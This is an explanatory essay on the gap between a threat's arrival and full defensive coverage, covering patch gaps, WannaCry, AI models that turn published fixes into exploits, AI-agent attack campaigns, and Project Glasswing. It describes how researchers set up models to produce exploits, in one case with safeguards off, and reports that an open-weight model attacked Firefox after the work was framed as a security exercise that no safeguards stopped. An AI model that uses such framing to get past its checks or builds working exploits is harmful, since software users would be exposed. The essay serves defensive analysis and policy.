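# Windows of vulnerability: the risk between the arrival of a threat and the full deployment of defences

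## Why a winning defence can arrive too late

A window of vulnerability is the time between when attackers can first use a capability and when defenders have protected enough of what it threatens. These windows occur in many fields. For example, customers take weeks to install a software fix, a new virus spreads while a health agency waits for a vaccine, or a government has to replace encryption that future computers may break. People can still come to harm because a defence arrives late, even if it is decisive once deployed.

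The idea draws on an older one from the study of war, the offence–defence balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in 1978 as a way of judging how likely states are to fight. Where attacking is cheap, neighbours have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1.

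Writers on cybersecurity later adopted the term but used it more loosely. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that they apply it to money, damage, coercive power and inconvenience, and that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. Because the ratio is hard to measure, claims that a technology favours one side tend to rest on arguments and simple models.

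A defence-dominant technology is one that gives defenders the advantage once it is fully deployed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go round the half-wall. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, apparently partly because of cost, and the German invasion plan relied on the gap. Walls can therefore be defence-dominant and still leave a country open to invasion for as long as they take to build.

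### The length of the window

The timing reduces to a subtraction. Call the date from which attackers can use the capability the threat date, and the date on which defenders have protected enough the protection date. Then:

window = protection date − threat date

If attackers can use a new technique from 1 March and defenders reach sufficient protection on 1 September, the window lasts six months. If defenders had reached it on 1 January, the result would be minus two months, meaning the window never opened. Planners can shorten a window by deploying protection sooner or by delaying attackers' access to the technique. They seldom know exactly when a threat arrives. Governments and criminal groups are believed to stockpile software flaws that nobody else has found, so a window may have been open for months before any defender learns of it.

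The protection date comes at the end of a chain of stages. Somebody has to invent the defence, then test that it works and breaks nothing else. Manufacturers have to produce it in quantity, which costs almost nothing for software and a great deal for vaccines or interceptor missiles. It then has to reach the places that need it, and the people there, who may be busy, sceptical or short of money, have to adopt it. The last stage is verification, without which a planner knows how many doses or updates went out, but not the coverage, meaning the share of systems, people or sites that the defence protects. Some stages can overlap. For example, a manufacturer can start production before the tests finish, at the risk of having to throw the product away. But speeding up one stage tenfold does little if another takes most of the time.

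In software, the later stages of defence have long been the slowest. Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) draws on earlier measurements in which about 80 percent of flaws had a fix ready on the day they became public, but after a hundred days only about half of all machines had fixes for half of all flaws. In a model fitted to such data, adopting fixes five times faster cut the peak number of exposed computers by about 25 percent, while writing every fix instantly cut it by about 13 percent. Organisations delay updates because an untested one might break their systems, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. The 2022 figures predate AI systems that find flaws in bulk, which seem to have lengthened the queue at the later stages. By 22 May 2026, maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious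 flaws that the AI company Anthropic had reported to them, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

### Thin coverage and full coverage

The example of the half-built wall suggests that the advantage can shift between attacker and defender while a defence is still spreading. Earlier definitions tended to treat the balance as fixed, so if $3 million of offence just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million should just beat $2 million. To generalise the idea of a shifting advantage, Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In two simple models, they found that growth in investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

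One of the models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, the attacker's effort turns up *A* of them and the defender's effort turns up *D*, each searching at random and independently. For efforts up to *N*, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. The attacker's advantage shrinks later because the defender has found nearly everything. If the defender puts in twice the attacker's effort,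 the numbers halve, but they still rise before they fall.

The other model concerns an invasion. An attacker can mass troops at a few points on a front, while the defender must spread out because it does not know where the attack will come. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, there are ten points of attack, with a limit of one unit of force at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If each army has one unit in total, 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do, even though the defender has filled each point to only half its limit.

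These curves show the effect of rising investment by both sides, not the course of a rollout over time. In the zero-day model, if the attacker's effort stays constant, every flaw the defender finds reduces the danger, starting with the first. The curves therefore give no reason to think that a little defence is worse than none. But a defender who builds up slowly while attackers build up at the same pace may pass through a worse period before reaching a better one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that their general model covers a single round of conflict and cannot represent coverage that changes over time. They expect the pattern to hold in models with several rounds but had not explored the question in depth.

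The result holds if four conditions are met. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. The defender must be able to fully protect every point. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to find a point with too little protection. Finally, a breakthrough at one point must do real damage overall. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target and a ship fires one at each incoming missile, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get past, and 20 out of 100, so more missiles on both sides favour the attacker. To reverse this trend, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and that many in the air would get in one another's way.

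For software, the argument is weak because it assumes a finite, fixed stock of flaws. Programmers add new ones all the time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a defensive advantage in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. Lohn and Jackson add that fuzzing, an automated technique that floods a program with varied inputs until it crashes, finds flaws quickly and then runs out of new ones to find. Crowds of human researchers slow down so gradually that there is no mathematical limit on the total they will eventually find in a sufficiently complex program. Tools that search faster should therefore bring saturation closer, but tools that search as inventively as people might keep finding flaws for as long as anyone runs them. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, however, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

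The defender may also never invest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the scaling argument describes large technology companies and leaves out most others. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A firm without such a policy stays below the level of spending at which defence would, in theory, start to win.

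### How much coverage is enough

The protection date depends on what counts as enough protection, which varies with how individual protections combine. Economists have studied this as a question about shared goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that theorists usually treated the total amount of a shared good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but that in many practical cases the smallest or largest single contribution determines it.

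Door locks reduce burglaries roughly in proportion to the number of houses that have them, as long as burglars choose houses at random. If burglars tried 50 random doors a year in a town of 1,000 houses, there would be 50 burglaries with no locks and 20 with locks on 600 houses. Each further lock would reduce the number slightly. But if burglars can see which doors have locks, they will make all 50 attempts on the other 400 houses. The locks will still protect their owners, but the town will have as many burglaries as before.

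Some defences do little until they reach a threshold. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that an army needs a certain number of troops for a given length of front, and that with fewer, an attacker can break through at the weak points. If the figure were 500 soldiers per kilometre, a 100-kilometre front would need 50,000 soldiers, and an army of 40,000 spread evenly would be too thin everywhere. Vaccination can also have a threshold, since an outbreak shrinks once enough people are immune.

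In Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Consider an office network of 200 computers in which an intruder who controls any one machine can reach all the rest. Updating 199 of them gives no protection against an intruder who can find the last one, even though coverage is 99.5 percent. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares such a system to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the least willing neighbour. When the costs of protection differ between participants, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. Hirshleifer also found, however, that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together.

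The invention stage fits the opposite rule, under which the best single effort counts for everyone. One laboratory can design a vaccine for the world, and one programmer can write the fix for a million computers. Adoption, however, requires each of the million owners to install the fix. This partly explains why a defence can exist for so long before it protects anybody.

The same rollout can therefore produce very different windows. Suppose a defence reaches another 10 percent of sites each month from the start of January, and attackers gain the capability at the end of April. If 70 percent coverage is enough, the window lasts three months, until the end of July. If one unprotected site defeats the whole defence, the window lasts six months, until the end of October. If every site counts separately, harm shrinks each month, and the protection date depends on how much loss the planners will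 accept. Comparing plans then requires calculating total exposure, which is the unprotected share added up over time.

### Why attackers often move sooner

Attackers can skip most of the stages that delay defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict, and several of them are about time. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, so they can start with whichever hospital or school has the worst defences, without a general rollout. Unlike defenders, they can tolerate tools that fail. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors, and such incidents make administrators cautious. Defenders also need approval to buy a tool or wipe a machine, while an intruder can load a new AI tool onto the victim's network without waiting for permission.

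AI has further shortened the time attackers need. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, cite a reported 2026 campaign against flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, in which the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits. The first break-in came in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

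A more skilled defender can still be breached. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes a million weaknesses, facing a weaker attacker that finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender had closed 99.9 percent of all weaknesses and the attacker's thousand were drawn at random, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 63 percent. That figure depends heavily on the draw being random. Lohn also considers the case in which the defender finds everything the attacker finds, which leaves the attacker no way in.

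Lohn also lists nine advantages for defenders, without declaring an overall winner. Defenders decide which machines connect to one another, who may log in and what stays off the internet, and they can settle much of this before a system goes live. They can watch their own networks and run large AI models on their own hardware, whereas an intruder who does heavy computing inside the victim's network, or sends large amounts of data out of it, risks discovery. An attacker usually has to get past several layers, and one mistake at any of them can end the operation. Defenders share what they learn, while attackers who share a technique also reveal it to defenders. Attacks on difficult targets can take months to prepare, although AI may shorten that.

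Several of these advantages do not depend on knowing the particular attack, so they are useful for preemptive hardening, which means strengthening systems before the threat date. Backups, paper ballots and manual controls limit the damage even from attacks nobody has thought of yet. Isolating a system can also provide interim protection, which reduces harm until the full defence arrives. These measures make systems less convenient to use, and someone has to accept that inconvenience before anything has gone wrong.

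In Lohn and Jackson's model, technology that speeds up attackers and defenders equally still leaves defenders worse off. If both could write their code instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without that technology, because installing the fixes would take as long as before.

Cosandal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, more attackers target a flaw as it attracts attention, while defenders must first discover the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear). Otherwise, a few flaws that go unrepaired for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average grows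 without limit.

Attackers can overtake defenders even when AI speeds up recruitment and discovery equally, as an example with invented numbers shows. If newcomers join at a weekly rate of 3 per attacker and attackers leave at a rate of 2, their number grows at a net rate of 1, and defenders who discover flaws at a rate of 1.5 stay ahead. If AI then doubles both recruitment and discovery but departures don't change, attackers grow at a rate of 4 while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 3. The total number of successful attacks stays finite if attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages. Whether or not they do, a defender who divides a fixed capacity between finding and repairing flaws suffers the fewest successful attacks when the rate of discovery equals the spare capacity for repair.

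## Software updates: attacks on systems that have not installed the fix

Security flaws in software often do the most damage after a fix exists. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied how this happens in *Windows of Vulnerability*, which divides the life of a flaw into seven events. A flaw is born when a programmer makes a mistake, usually without noticing. It is discovered when somebody sees that the mistake affects security, and disclosed when that person tells others. Correction comes when the software's maker issues a fix, publicity when the news spreads beyond specialists, and scripting when somebody writes a tool that lets people with little skill carry out the attack. These three events can happen in any order. The flaw dies when so few vulnerable machines are left that it no longer matters.

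Three researchers tested whether break-ins rise until a fix appears and then fall, using reports on three flaws in common internet server programs. The reports had been gathered by the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the break-ins came after the fix, and many machines stayed vulnerable for months or years. Ready-made attack tools did more to set off waves of attacks than disclosure of the flaws did. Three flaws are a small sample, and victims who report a break-in may differ from those who do not, but several large outbreaks have since followed the same pattern.

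The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on users' machines. A software maker may publish a fix in its source code weeks before releasing a version that includes it, and users may then take weeks to install that version. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, because it has been public for some number of days, N.

### What a fix reveals

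A person who finds a flaw normally tells the maker in private. The maker confirms the report, writes a fix, tests it and releases it with a short public notice. Murphy and Stone explain that the notice lists the affected versions and briefly describes the problem, so that customers can tell whether they need the update, but usually leaves out the details an attacker would want. Before AI began finding flaws in bulk, makers mostly released fixes on time. Project Zero, a Google team that gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it goes public, says that makers met the deadline, sometimes with an extension, in 96.9 percent of cases.

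The fix reveals more about the flaw than the notice does. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program and see what changed. Suppose a program has a million lines and the new version differs in three, which reject messages above a certain length. A reader can infer that the old version mishandled long messages. The comparison takes more skill when the maker keeps its source code secret, because the attacker has only the compiled program, which lacks the names and structure that make code readable. Makers can't keep fixes from attackers by sending them only to customers, because attackers can be customers too.

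Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, develops its software in public, so a fix appears in the source code before the version containing it is released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements, which makes them harder to pick out. A fix can also point attackers to similar mistakes in nearby code. In July 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing program for organisations, that nobody was known to have exploited. Murphy and Stone write that within days Chinese state attackers were breaking in through a similar flaw that had no fix yet, so even customers who had updated promptly were exposed.

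### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how a patch gap can lead to an international emergency. The US National Security Agency had known for years about a flaw in Windows and had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited it. After losing control of the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry, which used the tool, began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak.

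WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer, demanded a ransom, and copied itself to other machines on the network without any action by their users. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, although victims paid only about $250,000. US prosecutors blamed North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, prevented much greater damage by registering an internet address that turned out to act as an off switch.

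The date the threat arrived depends on the attacker. The National Security Agency could use the flaw long before any fix existed. Anyone skilled enough to work backwards from the fix could use it from 14 March, when the fix was released, and almost anyone could from 14 April, when the tool was published. An organisation that updated within 31 days was never exposed to the published tool, and one that took 58 days still escaped WannaCry.

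Many British hospitals had not installed the fix when WannaCry struck. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that the attack disrupted at least 34 percent of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and infected 595 general practices. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. In March and again in April, before the attack, its digital agency had told trusts to install the fix. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have updated them. The auditors added that even trusts without the fix could have kept WannaCry out in the meantime by managing their internet-facing firewalls.

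After WannaCry, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same leaked tool to spread through company networks. The attack began on 27 June 2017, 105 days after the fix was released.

### How quickly AI can turn a fix into an attack

Organisations could often update slowly without harm because few people could turn a fix into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw the fix repairs. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They then measured how quickly AI models from Anthropic, their employer, could turn fixes into exploits.

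For the first experiment, the researchers chose 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of this component from before and after the fix. It had no access to the internet or to the confidential report of the flaw. The easier task was to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, which shows that the model has located the flaw and can trigger it. The harder task was to take control. To test this, the researchers put a random secret in a file that web code should be unable to reach, and counted a success only if the model's program could read the secret. The models had three attempts at each flaw.

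Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and working exploits for eight. The first crash took about 12 minutes, the first exploit just under an hour, and all eight exploits roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and two exploits, and the older Opus 4.5 produced two crashes and no exploits. In a longer run of 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview caused a crash every time for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to ship these fixes after publishing them, so a model that started on the day of publication could have finished more than two weeks before most of the fixes reached users.

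The second experiment covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models worked from compiled files and public notices. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the flaws in under six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. Those 18 included 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Mythos Preview gained full control with eight flaws, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Other models caused crashes with 13 to 15 of the flaws but never gained control. By comparison, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

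A real campaign would be harder than these experiments. Xiao and colleagues report the best time out of three attempts, and their totals assume that an attacker works on every flaw at once. They tested the Firefox component outside the full browser. To exploit any of the Windows flaws, an attacker must already have a limited account on the machine. Attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The experiments used Anthropic's public models with their safeguards switched off. On the other hand, Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to install them.

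In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI attacked the whole Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the company Z.ai had released in August (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that such models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by six to seven months. GLM 5.3 received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on that version's release date. KIberblick reports that the model was first told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and then worked without help.

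The goal was to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

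Setting up and running the Firefox tests cost more than $100,000, although a criminal could reuse such a set-up many times. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so reading the fixes was not enough. The researchers reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues think that better prompts or newer models might succeed there. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

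Firefox users could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because the version containing the fix did not exist yet. In a hypothetical example, a fix becomes visible 19 days before release, an exploit follows after one day, and a company with 100 machines updates ten at the end of each day once the release is out. This leaves 1,800 machine-days of exposure before the release and 550 after it, a total of 2,350. Doubling the speed of installation would cut the total to 2,100, while releasing the fix after seven days instead of 19 would cut it to 1,150. If the exploit took 30 days to write, as it often did before AI, the original schedule would leave no exposure.

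Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the general release sooner. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days.

### What attackers have done

The time between a fix and the first attack was already shrinking before AI agents could write exploits. Mandiant, which Google owns, tracks the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) put it at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. Of the 138 flaws that Mandiant counted as exploited in 2023, attackers had used 97 before a fix existed. The series covers only flaws known to have been exploited, and better detection may account for part of the fall. Even so, autonomous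 agents cannot have caused a change that was mostly complete by 2023.

AI agents ran the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026, which hit 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*). GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reports in *Agents Gone Wild* that the attacker at one point broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No administrator could install an update in that time, so only protection that was already in place could help. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the two flaws as zero days, meaning that attackers exploited them before a fix was available. If so, the campaign is better evidence of how fast agents can attack than of the danger of leaving fixes uninstalled.

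News of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, leaked before PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October 2026. Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, together named PHP2Shell, on 17 October. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity started shortly after the fixes came out, and Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that the attempts soon reached the millions.

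Two security companies detected the threat later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) puts the first activity on the company's sensors about five hours before the flaws became public. A defender who relied on either company's data would have missed several days of exposure.

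By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the PHP flaws but only two successes against its deliberately vulnerable machines, both by the same attacker. That ratio is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary servers, since one competent attacker can do more than thousands of crude attempts. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network connected to the US government. But mass attacks had not yet appeared when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

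Installing updates promptly would not have stopped the first attacks on PHP, or on most of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 count. It can still prevent much of the harm, because the first attackers to use a secret flaw often choose a few valuable targets, and many more attackers use the flaw once it is public.

### Why organisations install fixes late

Administrators often have good reasons to wait before installing an update. They need to test it in case it breaks something, and many have to take a system out of service to install it. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) treats the decision as a balance of two risks. Waiting gives attackers more time, but it also gives other customers time to discover that the update is faulty. In the paper's data, the best times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release. That advice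 assumed that attackers were slow. If exploits arrive within a day, waiting becomes dangerous almost immediately, but faults in updates still take just as long to discover.

Some systems are hard to update. Critical ones often need somebody on site or a staged rollout that avoids downtime, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*. Industrial controllers and medical devices may have fixed maintenance periods, or accept software only from their manufacturer. Old systems may have no fix available. According to OffSeq, the PHP flaws affect every version since 5.4, released in 2012. PHP's developers released fixed versions for 8.2 and later, and source code that owners can use to repair 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Anyone running an older version must move to a newer one, which may mean rewriting parts of a website.

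Other delays come from suppliers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many products use. The fix was simple, and operators of ordinary web servers could install it quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and network equipment had to wait while each manufacturer added the fix to its software, tested it and sent it out. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

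An organisation may also miss a fix because it does not know what software it runs. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw and its fix. The US credit reporting agency Equifax began updating at once and believed within days that it had finished, but it had missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. Equifax had relied on its employees to remember which software ran on which machine. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic updating tools and a complete inventory, but the company had not acted on these recommendations. Murphy and Stone think that AI could maintain such an inventory and would probably have found the forgotten application. However, company networks differ, so each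 company would have to pay to adapt the tool to its own systems.

Many firms have never thought it worthwhile to spend much on security. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations, meaning firms that rely on old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. In the British government survey they cite, only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had trained staff in security in the past year. Spending so little may have been a reasonable gamble when vulnerable firms far outnumbered skilled attackers. AI makes each attack cheaper, so targets that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking. Firms tend to raise their security budgets only after an attack. If attackers hit many of them at once, they will compete for the same scarce specialists.

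A firm that decides to spend more may need years to catch up. It also bears only part of the harm from a breach, since customers suffer when criminals use their stolen passwords or card numbers. Murphy and Stone therefore expect firms to invest too little in advance, even when they judge their own risk correctly.

### Whether the damage will last

These findings could suggest that AI has given attackers a lasting advantage in software security. The worms of 2003, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, are a useful precedent. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 servers, reaching more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had released the fix six months earlier. In August, the Blaster worm spread to home and office computers 26 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

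Microsoft responded in 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. The firewall could block many attacks on flaws that had not yet been fixed, and automatic updates installed available fixes sooner. Progress was slow and incomplete, however. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, again after a fix was available, and WannaCry followed in 2017.

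Automatic updates should contain much of the new danger in browsers and other software that can restart without disrupting anyone. They do not help before a fix exists, and an attacker who takes over the update system can use it to reach every customer. NotPetya first spread in 2017 through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Other defences can protect systems for part of the time before a fix exists. On 24 September 2026 an attacker tried to exploit an undisclosed flaw in Citrix NetScaler Gateway, which companies use to give employees remote access. *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that GreyNoise's system flagged the behaviour as malicious within seconds, although it had no information about the flaw.

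Autumn 2026 brought so many serious disclosures that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. A few weeks without a worldwide outbreak are weak evidence that the system is working, since WannaCry came two months after its fix. But the record since 2003 suggests that a long, uneven recovery is more likely than permanent disaster. Browsers may be exposed for days, while hospital equipment and factory controllers could remain exposed for years.

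Faster updating does not help machines that cannot be updated. Xiao and colleagues suggest moving critical software to programming languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. This preemptive hardening works against flaws that nobody has found yet, but it takes years, and much old equipment will benefit only when its owner replaces it.

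## Project Glasswing: giving defenders stronger AI first

Hospitals and factories can do little to speed up updates to old equipment, but software developers could find and fix more flaws before attackers do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, tried to give these developers a head start. Both companies let selected defenders use their models' strongest cyber abilities while withholding those abilities from the public. Restricting a model postpones the threat date, and early access helps defenders bring the protection date forward.

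The strategy works only if defenders finish before similar models become widely available. If another company releases one to everybody in six months, defenders have six months to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them onto users' machines. After that, many more attackers will be able to find any flaws that remain.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this head start the "adaptation buffer". It is the time between a capability appearing in the best AI models and its becoming widely available. Her argument rests on two cost trends. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can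 therefore track who is building the most advanced AI by watching a few very large computing centres, but stopping anyone from using AI to hack a power grid is harder because the number of people who can reach the necessary level of ability keeps growing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping AI that could help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments restrict access to uranium. It proposes that governments track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers, and protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also calls for incentives for AI companies to detect and block malicious use.

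Toner accepts most of the premises, agreeing that some people would attempt such attacks, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks the comparison with uranium fails, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not kept shrinking. If it had, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on an AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year. She would rather use the delay to build resilience. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting new AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

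Toner also supports some restrictions, so the two sides partly agree. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which delays wide access to new capabilities. Researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can start preparing before any model has them.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens when the delay ends. A temporary delay is enough if defenders can use it to make an attack much harder. But if an attack has no affordable defence, it will be just as dangerous after the delay, which strengthens the case for indefinite control despite its drawbacks. Software seems to suit Toner's approach fairly well, because installing a fix permanently removes the flaw from that system.

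Toner does not claim her approach will succeed. AI might advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Operators of critical infrastructure might be very hard to reform. She is even less hopeful that adaptation can defend against AI systems that try to take control themselves.

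### Who received access, and what they found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the largest test of this strategy so far. Anthropic gave 11 launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

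Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. A third flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers have fixed all three.

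After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). "Serious" here means high or critical, the top two of four severity grades. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had fixes.

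Mozilla's results show more clearly that early access can lead to repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, the company found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla could make the repairs itself and send them to users through Firefox's automatic updates, without the long delays common elsewhere. The repairs did not make Firefox safe from AI, as Epoch AI's attacks on newer versions showed in the autumn.

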